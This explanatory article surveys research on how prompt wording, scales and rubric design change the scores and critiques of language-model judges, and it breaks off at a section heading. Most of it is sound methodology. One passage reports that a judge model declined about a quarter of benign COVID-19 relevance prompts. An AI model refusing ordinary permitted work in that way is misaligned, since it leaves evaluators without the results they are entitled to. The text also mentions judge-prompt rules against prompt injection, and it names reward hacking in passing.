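# How Prompt Wording and Rubric Criteria Change AI-Generated Feedback

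## What goes into the prompt of a model that writes feedback?

To generate feedback, a language model follows written instructions, called a prompt, to assess a piece of work such as a student's essay, a scientific paper, a computer program or another model's answer to a question. Researchers call the model a judge. It may produce a critique (written comments), a score, or both. Because the same prompt usually has to serve for many pieces of work, it is a template, a fixed text with gaps into which each new piece goes. The feedback depends on the template as well as the work, and people who read the feedback often never see the template.

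Developers use judges to compare language models on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. They also use judges to label training data. A judge scores answers or picks the better of two, and another model learns from the labels. UltraFeedback, a large collection of model-scored answers, was made this way. In education, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a judge on students' answers to four college chemistry questions, each with six to eight yes-or-no requirements.

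Scientific conferences have used AI feedback on a large scale. For AAAI-26, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, generated one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a system at ICLR 2025 that instead gave reviewers optional suggestions on more than 20,000 of their reviews. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found that 22.5% of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers under a complete ban on language models had used one anyway.

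The rubric, a written list of criteria that often describes what earns each score, comes from education and is much older than language models. Model judges became common from 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge chat assistants, partly on 80 questions called MT-Bench, and found that it agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Later benchmarks used far more detailed rubrics. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). By 2025 researchers were also training models on rubric scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the older method of checking an answer against a known solution as a rubric with a single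 criterion. Chen and colleagues divide this history into five phases, and in the last, models write their own rubrics. The boundaries are loose, since Constitutional AI, which they place in the first phase as a step in evaluation, already trained models on a model's judgements against written principles.

### The parts of a prompt

The prompt below is an invented example. Its complete text runs down the right-hand column, with placeholders in curly brackets.

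| Part | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced chemistry teacher. |
| Task | Assess a student's answer to an exam question. |
| Criteria | Consider correctness (are the statements true?) and clarity (could a classmate follow it?). |
| Scale | Give each quality a whole number from 1 to 3. |
| Score descriptions | For correctness, 3 means no errors, 2 means a slip that leaves the main point standing, and 1 means that the main point is wrong. For clarity, 3 means easy to follow throughout, 2 means hard to follow in places, and 1 means hard to follow as a whole. |
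| Reference answer | Compare the answer with this model answer: {model answer} |
| Order | Write your comments first and give the scores after them. |
| Output format | Address the comments to the student in one paragraph. Put both scores on a final line of their own. |
| Item | Question: {question} Student's answer: {answer} |

Few real prompts contain all of these parts. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives a minimal example: "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or B." This prompt doesn't define "better", so the judge has to use its own definition. Commey's improved version has four criteria (accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness), a scale from 1 to 5 for each, a short justification and a fixed output format. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result, since the paper's experiments concern other kinds of prompt.

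The role is usually a formality. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an "impartial judge", and the template in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses "a fair judge". The criteria matter more, but they can be vague. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without defining them or indicating which matters most. They introduced the list with "factors such as", so the judge may add its own criteria. For mathematics and reasoning, they cut the list to correctness and helpfulness. In one version they also told the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, so any difference in results from the default prompt could not be attributed to the criteria alone.

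Scales vary widely. Zheng and colleagues used 1 to 10 and did not say what separates a 6 from a 7. Rao and Callison-Burch consider level descriptions part of a rubric, and recommend short scales with every level clearly described. Their software accepts yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories, but deliberately excludes continuous scales. It also lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. Without that option, a judge has to give a verdict even on something it cannot check, such as the accuracy of a source it has never seen.

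A reference answer gives the judge something to check against. Zheng and colleagues added one for mathematics because a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 even on a problem it could solve when asked separately. The output format lets a program find the score. The template in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* requires exactly two lines, first the feedback and then a whole number from 0 to 4.

Some prompts also contain warnings about the judge's weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants. The prompts in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) include rules against prompt injection, in which the work being assessed contains instructions to the judge.

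One influential choice usually sits outside the prompt altogether, namely how to combine the verdicts on separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion describes the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The reward is then

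$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric has two desirable features, weighted 3 and 1, and one fault, weighted −2. If avoiding the fault earns credit, an answer that has only the first feature and avoids the fault scores (3 + 2)/6, or about 0.83. Rao and Callison-Burch instead subtract penalties from the points earned and divide by the total of the positive weights, which gives 3/4, or 0.75. The gap is wider for a blank page, which scores 2/6, or about 0.33, under the first formula because it avoids the fault, and 0 under the second. These differences arise even though the prompt and the judge's verdicts are identical, so anyone comparing scores from two systems has to check the formulas before attributing a difference to wording.

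### Scores, comparisons and critiques

A pointwise judge looks at one item by itself, while a pairwise judge looks at two and picks the better, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quickly, because *n* competing models make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise judging avoids this growth, but it may miss small differences between two good answers, and they expected its scores to drift more when the judge model changes. In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. Their cautious remedy was to run every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice.

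The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging tends to depend on the purpose. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences for training, and pointwise judging with grading and educational feedback, where a student needs to know how good an answer is, not just that it was better than another. A judge grading a mathematical solution pointwise must also decide how much credit a partly correct argument deserves, which a judge comparing two solutions can often avoid.

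A pointwise prompt may ask for a single overall score, like a holistic rubric in educational assessment, or for one score per criterion, like an analytic rubric. Chen and colleagues add a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no statement. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate request to reduce the halo effect, in which a general impression of the work makes the scores for different criteria more alike.

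A prompt can ask for a score, a critique or both. The pointwise judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* returns only a number from 0 to 9. Biswas and colleagues left all scores and recommendations out of the AAAI-26 reviews, which consisted of a synopsis, a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references. Their system used a series of prompts. The model examined each paper in five stages, on its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage had its own instructions, and the model also received the prompts and results of the earlier stages. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A change of wording in the first stage could therefore influence everything written afterwards.

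Changes in scores are easier to study than changes in critiques, because researchers can subtract one score from another. To compare critiques, they first have to decide what counts as a difference, such as which faults are mentioned or how harsh the tone is.

### Rewording a request and changing what it asks for

Suppose a teacher runs a prompt like the invented one on a set of answers, but asks for one overall score for each, then edits the prompt and runs it again. Some of the scores change, and whether that is a fault depends on what the teacher edited.

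If the teacher only reworded the request, the scores should stay the same. A paraphrase is meant to ask for the same judgement, so any shift is measurement error. Part of that error may have nothing to do with the wording, since a judge's scores can also differ when the identical prompt runs twice. If the teacher instead deleted the clarity criterion and kept correctness, scores should rise for muddled answers with sound chemistry and fall for fluent answers with bad chemistry. Unchanged scores would mean that the new instruction had no effect on the judge.

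Prompt sensitivity is how much a judge's output changes when the instructions change and the item stays the same. It is a fault when only the wording changes but a requirement when the criterion does, so a sensitivity figure means little unless the reader knows which change was tested. Testing a change of criterion also requires items on which the criteria conflict, as well as a count of changed verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote some of these items into CHARM-100, their set of 100 chatbot conversations, including replies that are factually wrong but read naturally.

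The distinction resembles an older one in measurement theory. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric as a measuring instrument and separate its reliability (whether its results can be reproduced) from its content validity (whether its criteria cover what the user wants to measure). Reliability does not guarantee validity. A judge can follow a rubric faithfully, give the same verdict under every paraphrase of it, and still reward the wrong work because the rubric gives too much weight to less essential requirements. Aich, Qi and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to requirements that a panel considered less essential. The panel was five expert personas simulated by a language model, so the count depends on how accurate that simulation is.

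In practice, it is not always clear which kind of change one has made. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) call two instructions a paraphrase pair if they request the same decision about the same item and differ only in phrasing. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each with a request to answer yes or no. They checked that both versions allow the same answers and that "yes" means the same thing in each. In an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent judges look inconsistent.

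No such check can establish that "accurate" and "factually correct" are synonyms. A careful reader might call the statement that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius factually correct but hesitate to call it accurate, because it leaves out the air pressure. If a judge's answer changes from one wording to the other, the judge may be unstable, or the change may reflect a distinction that some people also make. Bellibatlu and colleagues concede that the equivalence is an assumption and that the threshold for a "yes" may differ between the two phrasings. They did not have people or an independent model rate whether the phrasings in each pair mean the same thing.

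"Be strict" is a harder case. In a pointwise prompt, it asks for a higher standard, so scores should drop while the ranking of the answers stays roughly the same. In a pairwise prompt, being equally strict with both answers gives no reason to change the winner, so the phrase should act like a paraphrase. But prompt writers seldom use the phrase alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compares a standard instruction to choose the better or correct answer with a strict one, which adds that a response with any material error of fact or instruction-following should lose. The paper treats the strict version as a perturbation and the resulting change as a sign that the verdict is risky.

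However, the added rule changes the criterion. Suppose one answer is rich and useful but contains a material error, and the other is thin but flawless. A judge could reasonably prefer the rich answer under the standard instruction but would have to choose the thin one under the strict instruction, so a switch would show that it followed the rule rather than that it was unstable. If both answers contain errors, both should lose under the rule, but the output format still requires a winner. This may matter little for Ba and colleagues, who want to pick out verdicts that a person should check, since a verdict that depends on the standard applied is probably worth checking. It would matter a great deal to anyone who used the same switches to measure how badly judges cope with rewording.

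## How much do verdicts change when only the instruction is reworded?

An AI judge's verdict can change even when the prompt does not, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable word, small variations in the computation can change a close verdict. Researchers testing the effect of rewording therefore first need to measure how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated.

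Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this noise by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. The 29 questions covered ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. The flip rate, the share of trials that went against the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge 28% of the questions exceeded 20%. One question reached 56%; a rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

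If the flip rate on a question is 14%, meaning that 14% of trials go against the majority, two trials picked at random disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), because either one could be the trial that goes against the majority. The same judges also scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the average gap between the two answers to a question (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other).

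These figures are probably higher than they would be on ordinary work, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10. The order of the two answers also varied at random between pairwise trials, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would produce flips too. At temperature zero, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's service, though the changing order could account for some of them.

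### Separating the wording from the noise

In the JudgeSense benchmark, Bellibatlu and colleagues have the judge assess each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the prompt. Paraphrase agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict from both wordings. Repeat agreement is the share that get the same verdict from two runs of the same wording, averaged over both wordings. They measure prompt sensitivity as paraphrase agreement minus repeat agreement. A difference of −0.05 means that rewording the prompt changes about five more verdicts per hundred than rerunning it unchanged.

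The difference has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that, for one item, a judge returns verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ under the second, and that the runs are independent. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two runs with the first wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and two with the second agree with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting the mean of these last two from the first gives

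$$\sum_k p_k q_k-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(p_k^2+q_k^2\right)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(p_k-q_k\right)^2,$$

because $(p_k-q_k)^2=p_k^2-2p_kq_k+q_k^2$. The difference is therefore minus half the summed squared gap between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose the judge answers YES with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. Paraphrase agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Repeat agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for the first wording and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for the second, with a mean of 0.67. The difference is −0.09, and the formula gives the same result, since half of (0.3² + 0.3²) is 0.09. Without the correction, all of the 42% disagreement would seem to come from the change in wording, although most of it is noise.

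A square cannot be negative, so the true difference is never above zero, and it equals zero only if both wordings produce exactly the same probabilities, which few pairs of prompts would do. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore argue that a statistically significant loss of agreement mostly shows that the study was large enough to detect one. They instead ask whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. On a yes-or-no question, the loss is the square of the shift in the probability of YES, so 0.02 corresponds to a shift of about 14 percentage points on every item. For a judge that always gives the same verdict to the same prompt, it means one changed verdict in fifty.

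Under this formula, a noisy judge can also look falsely stable. Suppose the probability of YES is 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under the other. If the judge samples its answers, the loss on this item is only 0.04, because two runs of the same prompt already disagree 48% of the time. At temperature zero, the same judge should always answer YES to the first wording and NO to the second, for a loss of 1.

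Bellibatlu and colleagues observed something similar when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, a layer of software for multi-step tasks. The harness handled items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On a task about the coherence of summaries, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 when the model was run directly to 0.684 through the harness, and paraphrase agreement fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less dependable. They therefore excluded any result with repeat agreement below 0.90, which removed 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task.

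### What JudgeSense found

JudgeSense contains 880 items from four collections with human labels. Depending on the task, the judge decides whether a statement is factually correct, rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages for a search query, or picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each task has five templates, and each item comes with two of them. The templates are a sentence or two long and differ very little. For relevance, the judge is asked which passage is more relevant in one template and told to pick the passage with higher relevance in another. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges from eight companies, 24 of them at temperature zero.

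| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Average loss of agreement | Above 0.02 with judges grouped by company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 250 | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 130 | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | 250 | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | Not established |

Rewording the prompt changed about 18 more coherence ratings per hundred than rerunning the same prompt unchanged. On the other tasks, it changed three to six more verdicts per hundred.

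The grouping by company matters because models from one company share training data and methods, so three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 are not three independent pieces of evidence. If all the judges counted as independent, all four losses would clear the threshold. With grouping, preference narrowly misses it and relevance misses it by a wide margin. Using judges from too few companies can mislead. In an intermediate version of the study, Bellibatlu and colleagues used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that claim after finding that, with 25 judges, the two mattered about equally.

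The judges differed most on coherence. The loss was 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and 0.062 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's repeat agreement was 0.902, barely enough for its result to count, so some of its stability may be noise. Figures for single judges are also much less reliable than the averages. In 36 of the 87 usable results, the sample was too small to detect an effect of the size observed.

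The loss on coherence is large partly because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues recoded ratings of 4 or 5 as high and ratings of 1 to 3 as low, the loss fell by 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. That is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality, instead of three times. The size of the drop depends on where the line between high and low falls. The judges also still rated coherence on five points rather than answering a yes-or-no question, so the result is only a rough guide to how a two-way scale would behave.

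Asking yes-or-no questions doesn't necessarily make a judge more stable, because the verdict can stay the same when the judge's probabilities shift. A rewording may reduce the probability of YES from near certainty to just over half, but a judge at temperature zero would still answer YES both times. On a five-point scale, a similar shift could turn a 4 into a 3, and most of the changed coherence ratings did move by only one point. A one-point change may matter little when chatbots are ranked by their average over hundreds of summaries, but it would matter considerably to a student whose essay gets a single mark out of five.

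Judges were also least accurate on the coherence task. Only 6 of the 25 matched the human experts' ratings on at least 40% of the summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched on about 35%. The sensitivity measure ignores accuracy, so it does not penalize a judge for being consistently wrong.

Larger models were not reliably more stable. The clearest comparison is among three Qwen3 models, which share a developer and generation. On factuality, the loss was 0.060 for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.042 for the 14-billion model and 0.044 for the 32-billion model. On relevance, the losses were 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, so the middle model did best. On coherence, only the largest model repeated its own ratings often enough for the result to count, and its loss was 0.272. These results give no reason to expect larger models to be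 more stable, though three models from one family are too few to rule it out.

JudgeSense has no results for OpenAI's models. Bellibatlu and colleagues had access to the GPT models through a subscription service, but the service did not disclose settings such as temperature, and OpenAI's openly available models were too slow on a free service to finish the test. The set of judges also leans towards small and medium-sized models because three flagship models were too expensive. Where a provider allowed it, the researchers switched off the reasoning that many models write before answering, so a judge that reasons at length first might behave differently.

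### A benchmark that had to start again

The first version of JudgeSense, which its makers withdrew after review, shows how easily such a study can go wrong. It tested nine judges and reported that rewording changed between 36.8% and 37.1% of factuality verdicts for eight of them, even though those eight came from six companies and differed greatly in size.

One of the five templates caused this by reversing the meaning of the answers. Its question was whether a response contained factual errors, so a judge that considered the response accurate had to answer NO under that template and YES under the other four. The scoring compared the raw answers, so it counted every correct pair of this kind as a disagreement. After the researchers reversed the answers to that template, agreement rose from 0.63 to 1.00 for the eight judges, and from 0.71 to 0.88 for the ninth, Mistral 7B.

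The first version's scoring would also have rewarded the judge that got it wrong. A judge that answers YES both times is calling a response accurate and then saying that it contains errors, yet this would have been recorded as perfect consistency. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) examines this failure, in which a judge answers yes to both a statement and its negation. It is worth testing for, but such a test measures whether the judge understands a negative question, not whether it gives the same answer to two equivalent questions.

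Bellibatlu and colleagues now treat the same rate across every model as a sign that the rate probably comes from the test and not from the models. They had already used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the paired wordings were equivalent, but it flagged only six of the factuality pairs. At least 32 pairs with the reversed template stayed in the data and produced near-universal disagreement.

The pairwise tasks were also flawed because the correct answer always came first. Eight of the nine judges answered A every time. Their agreement was a perfect 1.00, but nobody could tell whether they had recognised the better answer or just picked the first one. The new version presents every pair in both orders. The first version also described its items as coming from established benchmarks, although the researchers had written 75 items directly into the program.

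Even the rebuilt version had a serious error before its release. The program assigned templates in a fixed rotation and alternated correct and incorrect statements in step with it, so the template revealed the right answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the error by checking how well a rule that ignores the meaning of the text could score, and they now publish such scores with the benchmark. Always answering A is right 50% of the time on both pairwise tasks, and always picking the longer text is right 48% of the time on relevance and 51% on preference.

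### Evidence from other kinds of rewording

The withdrawn version included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but its data are too flawed to make up for the missing OpenAI models. Yagubyan offers some evidence on a much smaller scale. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, also used a second prompt on ten of the questions, one from each category, with 20 trials for each combination of judge, prompt and question. The first prompt told the judge that it was impartial, and the second asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 pairs of judge and question, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

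Noise alone probably doesn't explain all five changes. In the main experiment, the majority verdict from 20 trials matched the majority verdict from all 50 about 97% of the time, so one or two of the 20 cases might have changed without any rewording. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, which changed the procedure as well as the wording. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 49%, even if the cases were independent. The experiment supports the view that OpenAI's models are sensitive to prompts too, but 25% is not a reliable estimate of the general rate.

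Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made three copies of each prompt with edits that a person might not notice. One copy had typos in five prominent words, one had three extra line breaks, and one had synonyms in place of five verbs or adjectives. Seven judges, all at temperature zero, then scored summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and AI-generated images using the original prompt and each copy.

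Item response theory comes from educational testing. A raw exam mark mixes up the ability of the student with the difficulty of the questions, and the theory estimates both from the pattern of answers across many students and questions. In this study, each piece of work takes the place of a student and each version of the prompt takes the place of an exam question. Piece $j$ has an estimated quality $\theta_j$, which is the same for all four versions of the prompt. The probability that it receives a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ is

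$$P(Y_{pj}\geq k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here the threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a piece has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply this version separates work above that threshold from work below it. Suppose $\alpha_p$ is 1 and a summary has a quality of 0.5. If the threshold for a 4 is also 0.5, the summary has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or more. If typing errors in the prompt raise the threshold to 1, the chance drops to 38%, although the summary has not changed.

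For each version of the prompt, Choi and colleagues calculate how much the estimated quality varies among pieces that received the same score. They do this instead of comparing these thresholds directly because some judges use the whole scale and others only part of it. Their measure of consistency, $C_V$, is the standard deviation of this spread across the four versions, divided by its mean, and they accept values up to 0.10. A second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between the pieces rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They want this to be at least 0.70.

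No judge met both standards on every criterion, and the failures followed no obvious pattern. For summaries, GPT-4o had a $C_V$ of 0.06 on fluency and 0.29 on coherence, while GPT-4o-mini had 0.60 on fluency and 0.06 on coherence. For chatbot answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash was very consistent on helpfulness (0.03) and just acceptable on correctness (0.10), but the largest Qwen3 model in the study had 0.37 on helpfulness and 0.25 on correctness. Judgements of images were the least consistent, with values from 0.16 to 1.32, so none met the standard for $C_V$.

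$C_V$ does not show how many scores changed or in which direction. If typing errors made a judge lower every score by one point, $C_V$ would be zero because the same pieces would still share a score. The judges also ran each version of the prompt only once, so some of the variation may be the kind of noise that Yagubyan found at temperature zero. The estimated quality comes from the judge's own scores, not from any outside standard.

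Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent on text, which seems to conflict with JudgeSense, but their figures are mixed. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was more consistent than the 30-billion-parameter one on all four criteria for summaries. For chatbot answers, it was less consistent on helpfulness (0.37 against 0.27), coherence (0.78 against 0.21) and verbosity (0.74 against 0.20). Neither study supports choosing a larger judge to avoid prompt sensitivity.

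The judges also received more detailed instructions for scoring conversations. For GPT-4o, $C_V$ on naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 4 Scout, the detailed instructions alone raised it from 0.33 to 0.44. So detail often helps, but prompt writers would have to check its effect on the judge they use.

### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a fault of the scoring?

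Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue instead that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes from crude methods of marking answers. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, and used a judge only to mark the answers.

The traditional way to mark multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. For open-ended questions, a program often extracts the answer and compares its words with those of the solution. Both methods take little computation, but they can mark a correct answer wrong because its form is unexpected. If a new template leads a model to answer in a different form, its measured accuracy can fall sharply even though its ability hasn't changed.

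On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Hua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means they are identical, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions.

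A comparison on mathematics supports their explanation. The traditional program used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and rankings were very stable under both the program and the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for each. The instability therefore comes from crude matching, which a carefully written program can avoid as well as a judge can.

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which they present as evidence that templates have little effect. But correctness varied on the other 27%, and on 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, so the result is less reassuring than they suggest. Average accuracy can hide such changes because a template that makes some answers worse may improve others. Since the check had no repeat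 baseline and relied on people to decide what was correct, it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the wording, only that crude matching does not explain it.

Hua and colleagues also did not test whether rewording the judge's own instructions changes its verdicts. They did replace Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on one benchmark, and got almost the same results. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that if a judge removes prompt sensitivity from a benchmark, one still has to measure how much the judge introduces. The judge's task in Hua and colleagues' study was also unusually easy, because the prompt contained the correct answer and the judge only had to decide whether the response matched it. A judge rating the coherence of a summary has no correct answer to compare it with.

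Still, the criticism of rigid matching applies to some extent to JudgeSense, which counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement. Two of its relevance templates do not require a single-letter answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33% of the responses on one side of the comparison were unreadable, against 12% on the other, so the apparent effect of wording was largely a difference in format. Sonnet also declined to answer about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which concern COVID-19 research, although Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude Sonnet's relevance result for both reasons. The large loss on coherence is harder to attribute to format, since most of those disagreements were between two readable ratings one point apart.

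## Do the wording and layout of a rubric change the scores?

A rubric can vary in many more ways than the one-line instructions in JudgeSense. The writer chooses whether to describe strengths or failings, how fully to describe each score, what order to list the scores and criteria in, and where the scale begins and ends. Some of these choices change only how the rubric looks, but others give the judge new information, such as adding descriptions to a bare scale.

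### Tone

Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rescore ten US history essays that experts had already graded. The essays and their rubric came from the College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams for American school students. Each model used the original rubric, an affirming version with positive wording, and a deficit-oriented version with negative wording.

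Scores matched the experts' exactly most often with the original rubric, about 74% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 6, scores averaged 0.2 points above the experts' with the affirming rubric and 1.2 points below with the deficit-oriented one.

Ten essays are enough to suggest that negative wording can lower scores, but too few to show by how much. If the gap between judge and expert varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average would be about 0.3 (1/√10). A drop of 1.2 would then be hard to attribute to chance, while a rise of 0.2 could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between judges is weaker still, because it comes from only some of the ten essays. On those the experts scored 3 or 4, Gemini lowered the score under the deficit-oriented rubric 299% more often than GPT-4o, or about four times as often.

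The edits may also have changed more than the tone. Pol and Xie checked them with SBERT, a program that represents a text as a list of numbers, and required a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. Texts on the same topic can be very similar by this measure and still set different standards. For example, one rubric might award a point for a defensible thesis, and another might withhold the point if the thesis is vague or unsupported, which gives the judge more reasons to refuse the point. Some of the 1.2-point drop could therefore come from a stricter criterion.

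### Score descriptions and other detail

Adding detail to a rubric does not always improve the scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that removing the evaluation criteria from a prompt lowered the correlation with human scores more than removing the reference answer did. But the correlation was highest when the prompt described only scores 1 and 5, leaving the judge to infer the levels between them. The judges were also fairly consistent without any score descriptions, so consistent scores do not show that a rubric is detailed enough.

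In tests by Choi and colleagues, detailed instructions barely improved marginal reliability, which reflects how well the scores separate one piece from another. Changing the number of points on the scale did affect reliability.

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities. They varied three parts of the prompt, each with three settings, and tested each model with all 27 combinations.

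| Part of the prompt | First setting | Second setting | Third setting | Share of variation in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No rubric | Short descriptions of the grade bands | Full rubric for the assignment | Gemini 57% |
| Calibration | None | Usual distribution of grades | Distribution, plus a warning that models bunch their scores near the average | Claude 24% |
| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Assess content, evidence and clarity, then give one mark | Choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, then give a mark | GPT 35%, Claude 32% |

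Corsi and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square error for each combination. This is a typical gap between the model's mark and the human mark, with extra weight given to large misses. They then estimated what share of the variation in this error across the 27 prompts came from each part. The last column of the table lists only the statistically significant shares.

They call prompt sensitivity model-specific because no part of the prompt had a significant effect for all three models. The scoring strategy mattered most for GPT and the criteria mattered most for Gemini, so someone who generalized from GPT would overlook the criteria. The evidence is suggestive, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's 35% runs from 8% to 60%. Also, a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another don't establish that the models differ, which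 would take a direct comparison of the effects.

The shares also don't show how sensitive each model was to the prompt overall. GPT's 35% is a large share of a small effect. In a separate analysis of the individual marks, the prompt accounted for 0.4% of the variation for GPT, compared with 1.2% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini.

Small shifts in each mark can still matter if they all go in the same direction. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had an error of 5.8 marks out of 100 and put 74% of essays in the right grade band. The worst had an error of 10.9 marks and put 48% in the right band. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced a smaller error than the worst combination, at 7.0 marks. The best combination used Gemini and the worst used Claude, so the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. Picking the extremes after seeing the results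 also exaggerates the gap. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound, and have kept back 611 essays for a later test.

Including the full rubric did not always make the scores accurate. At the second university, both the best and the worst combinations included it, and at the third, the best combination had no rubric. A model's error can also fall without the model getting better at judging individual essays. For example, telling it that about a quarter of the essays receive a First, the highest UK grade, may bring the average and spread of its scores closer to those of the human markers without helping it recognise which essays deserve a First.

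### Order of the scores and criteria

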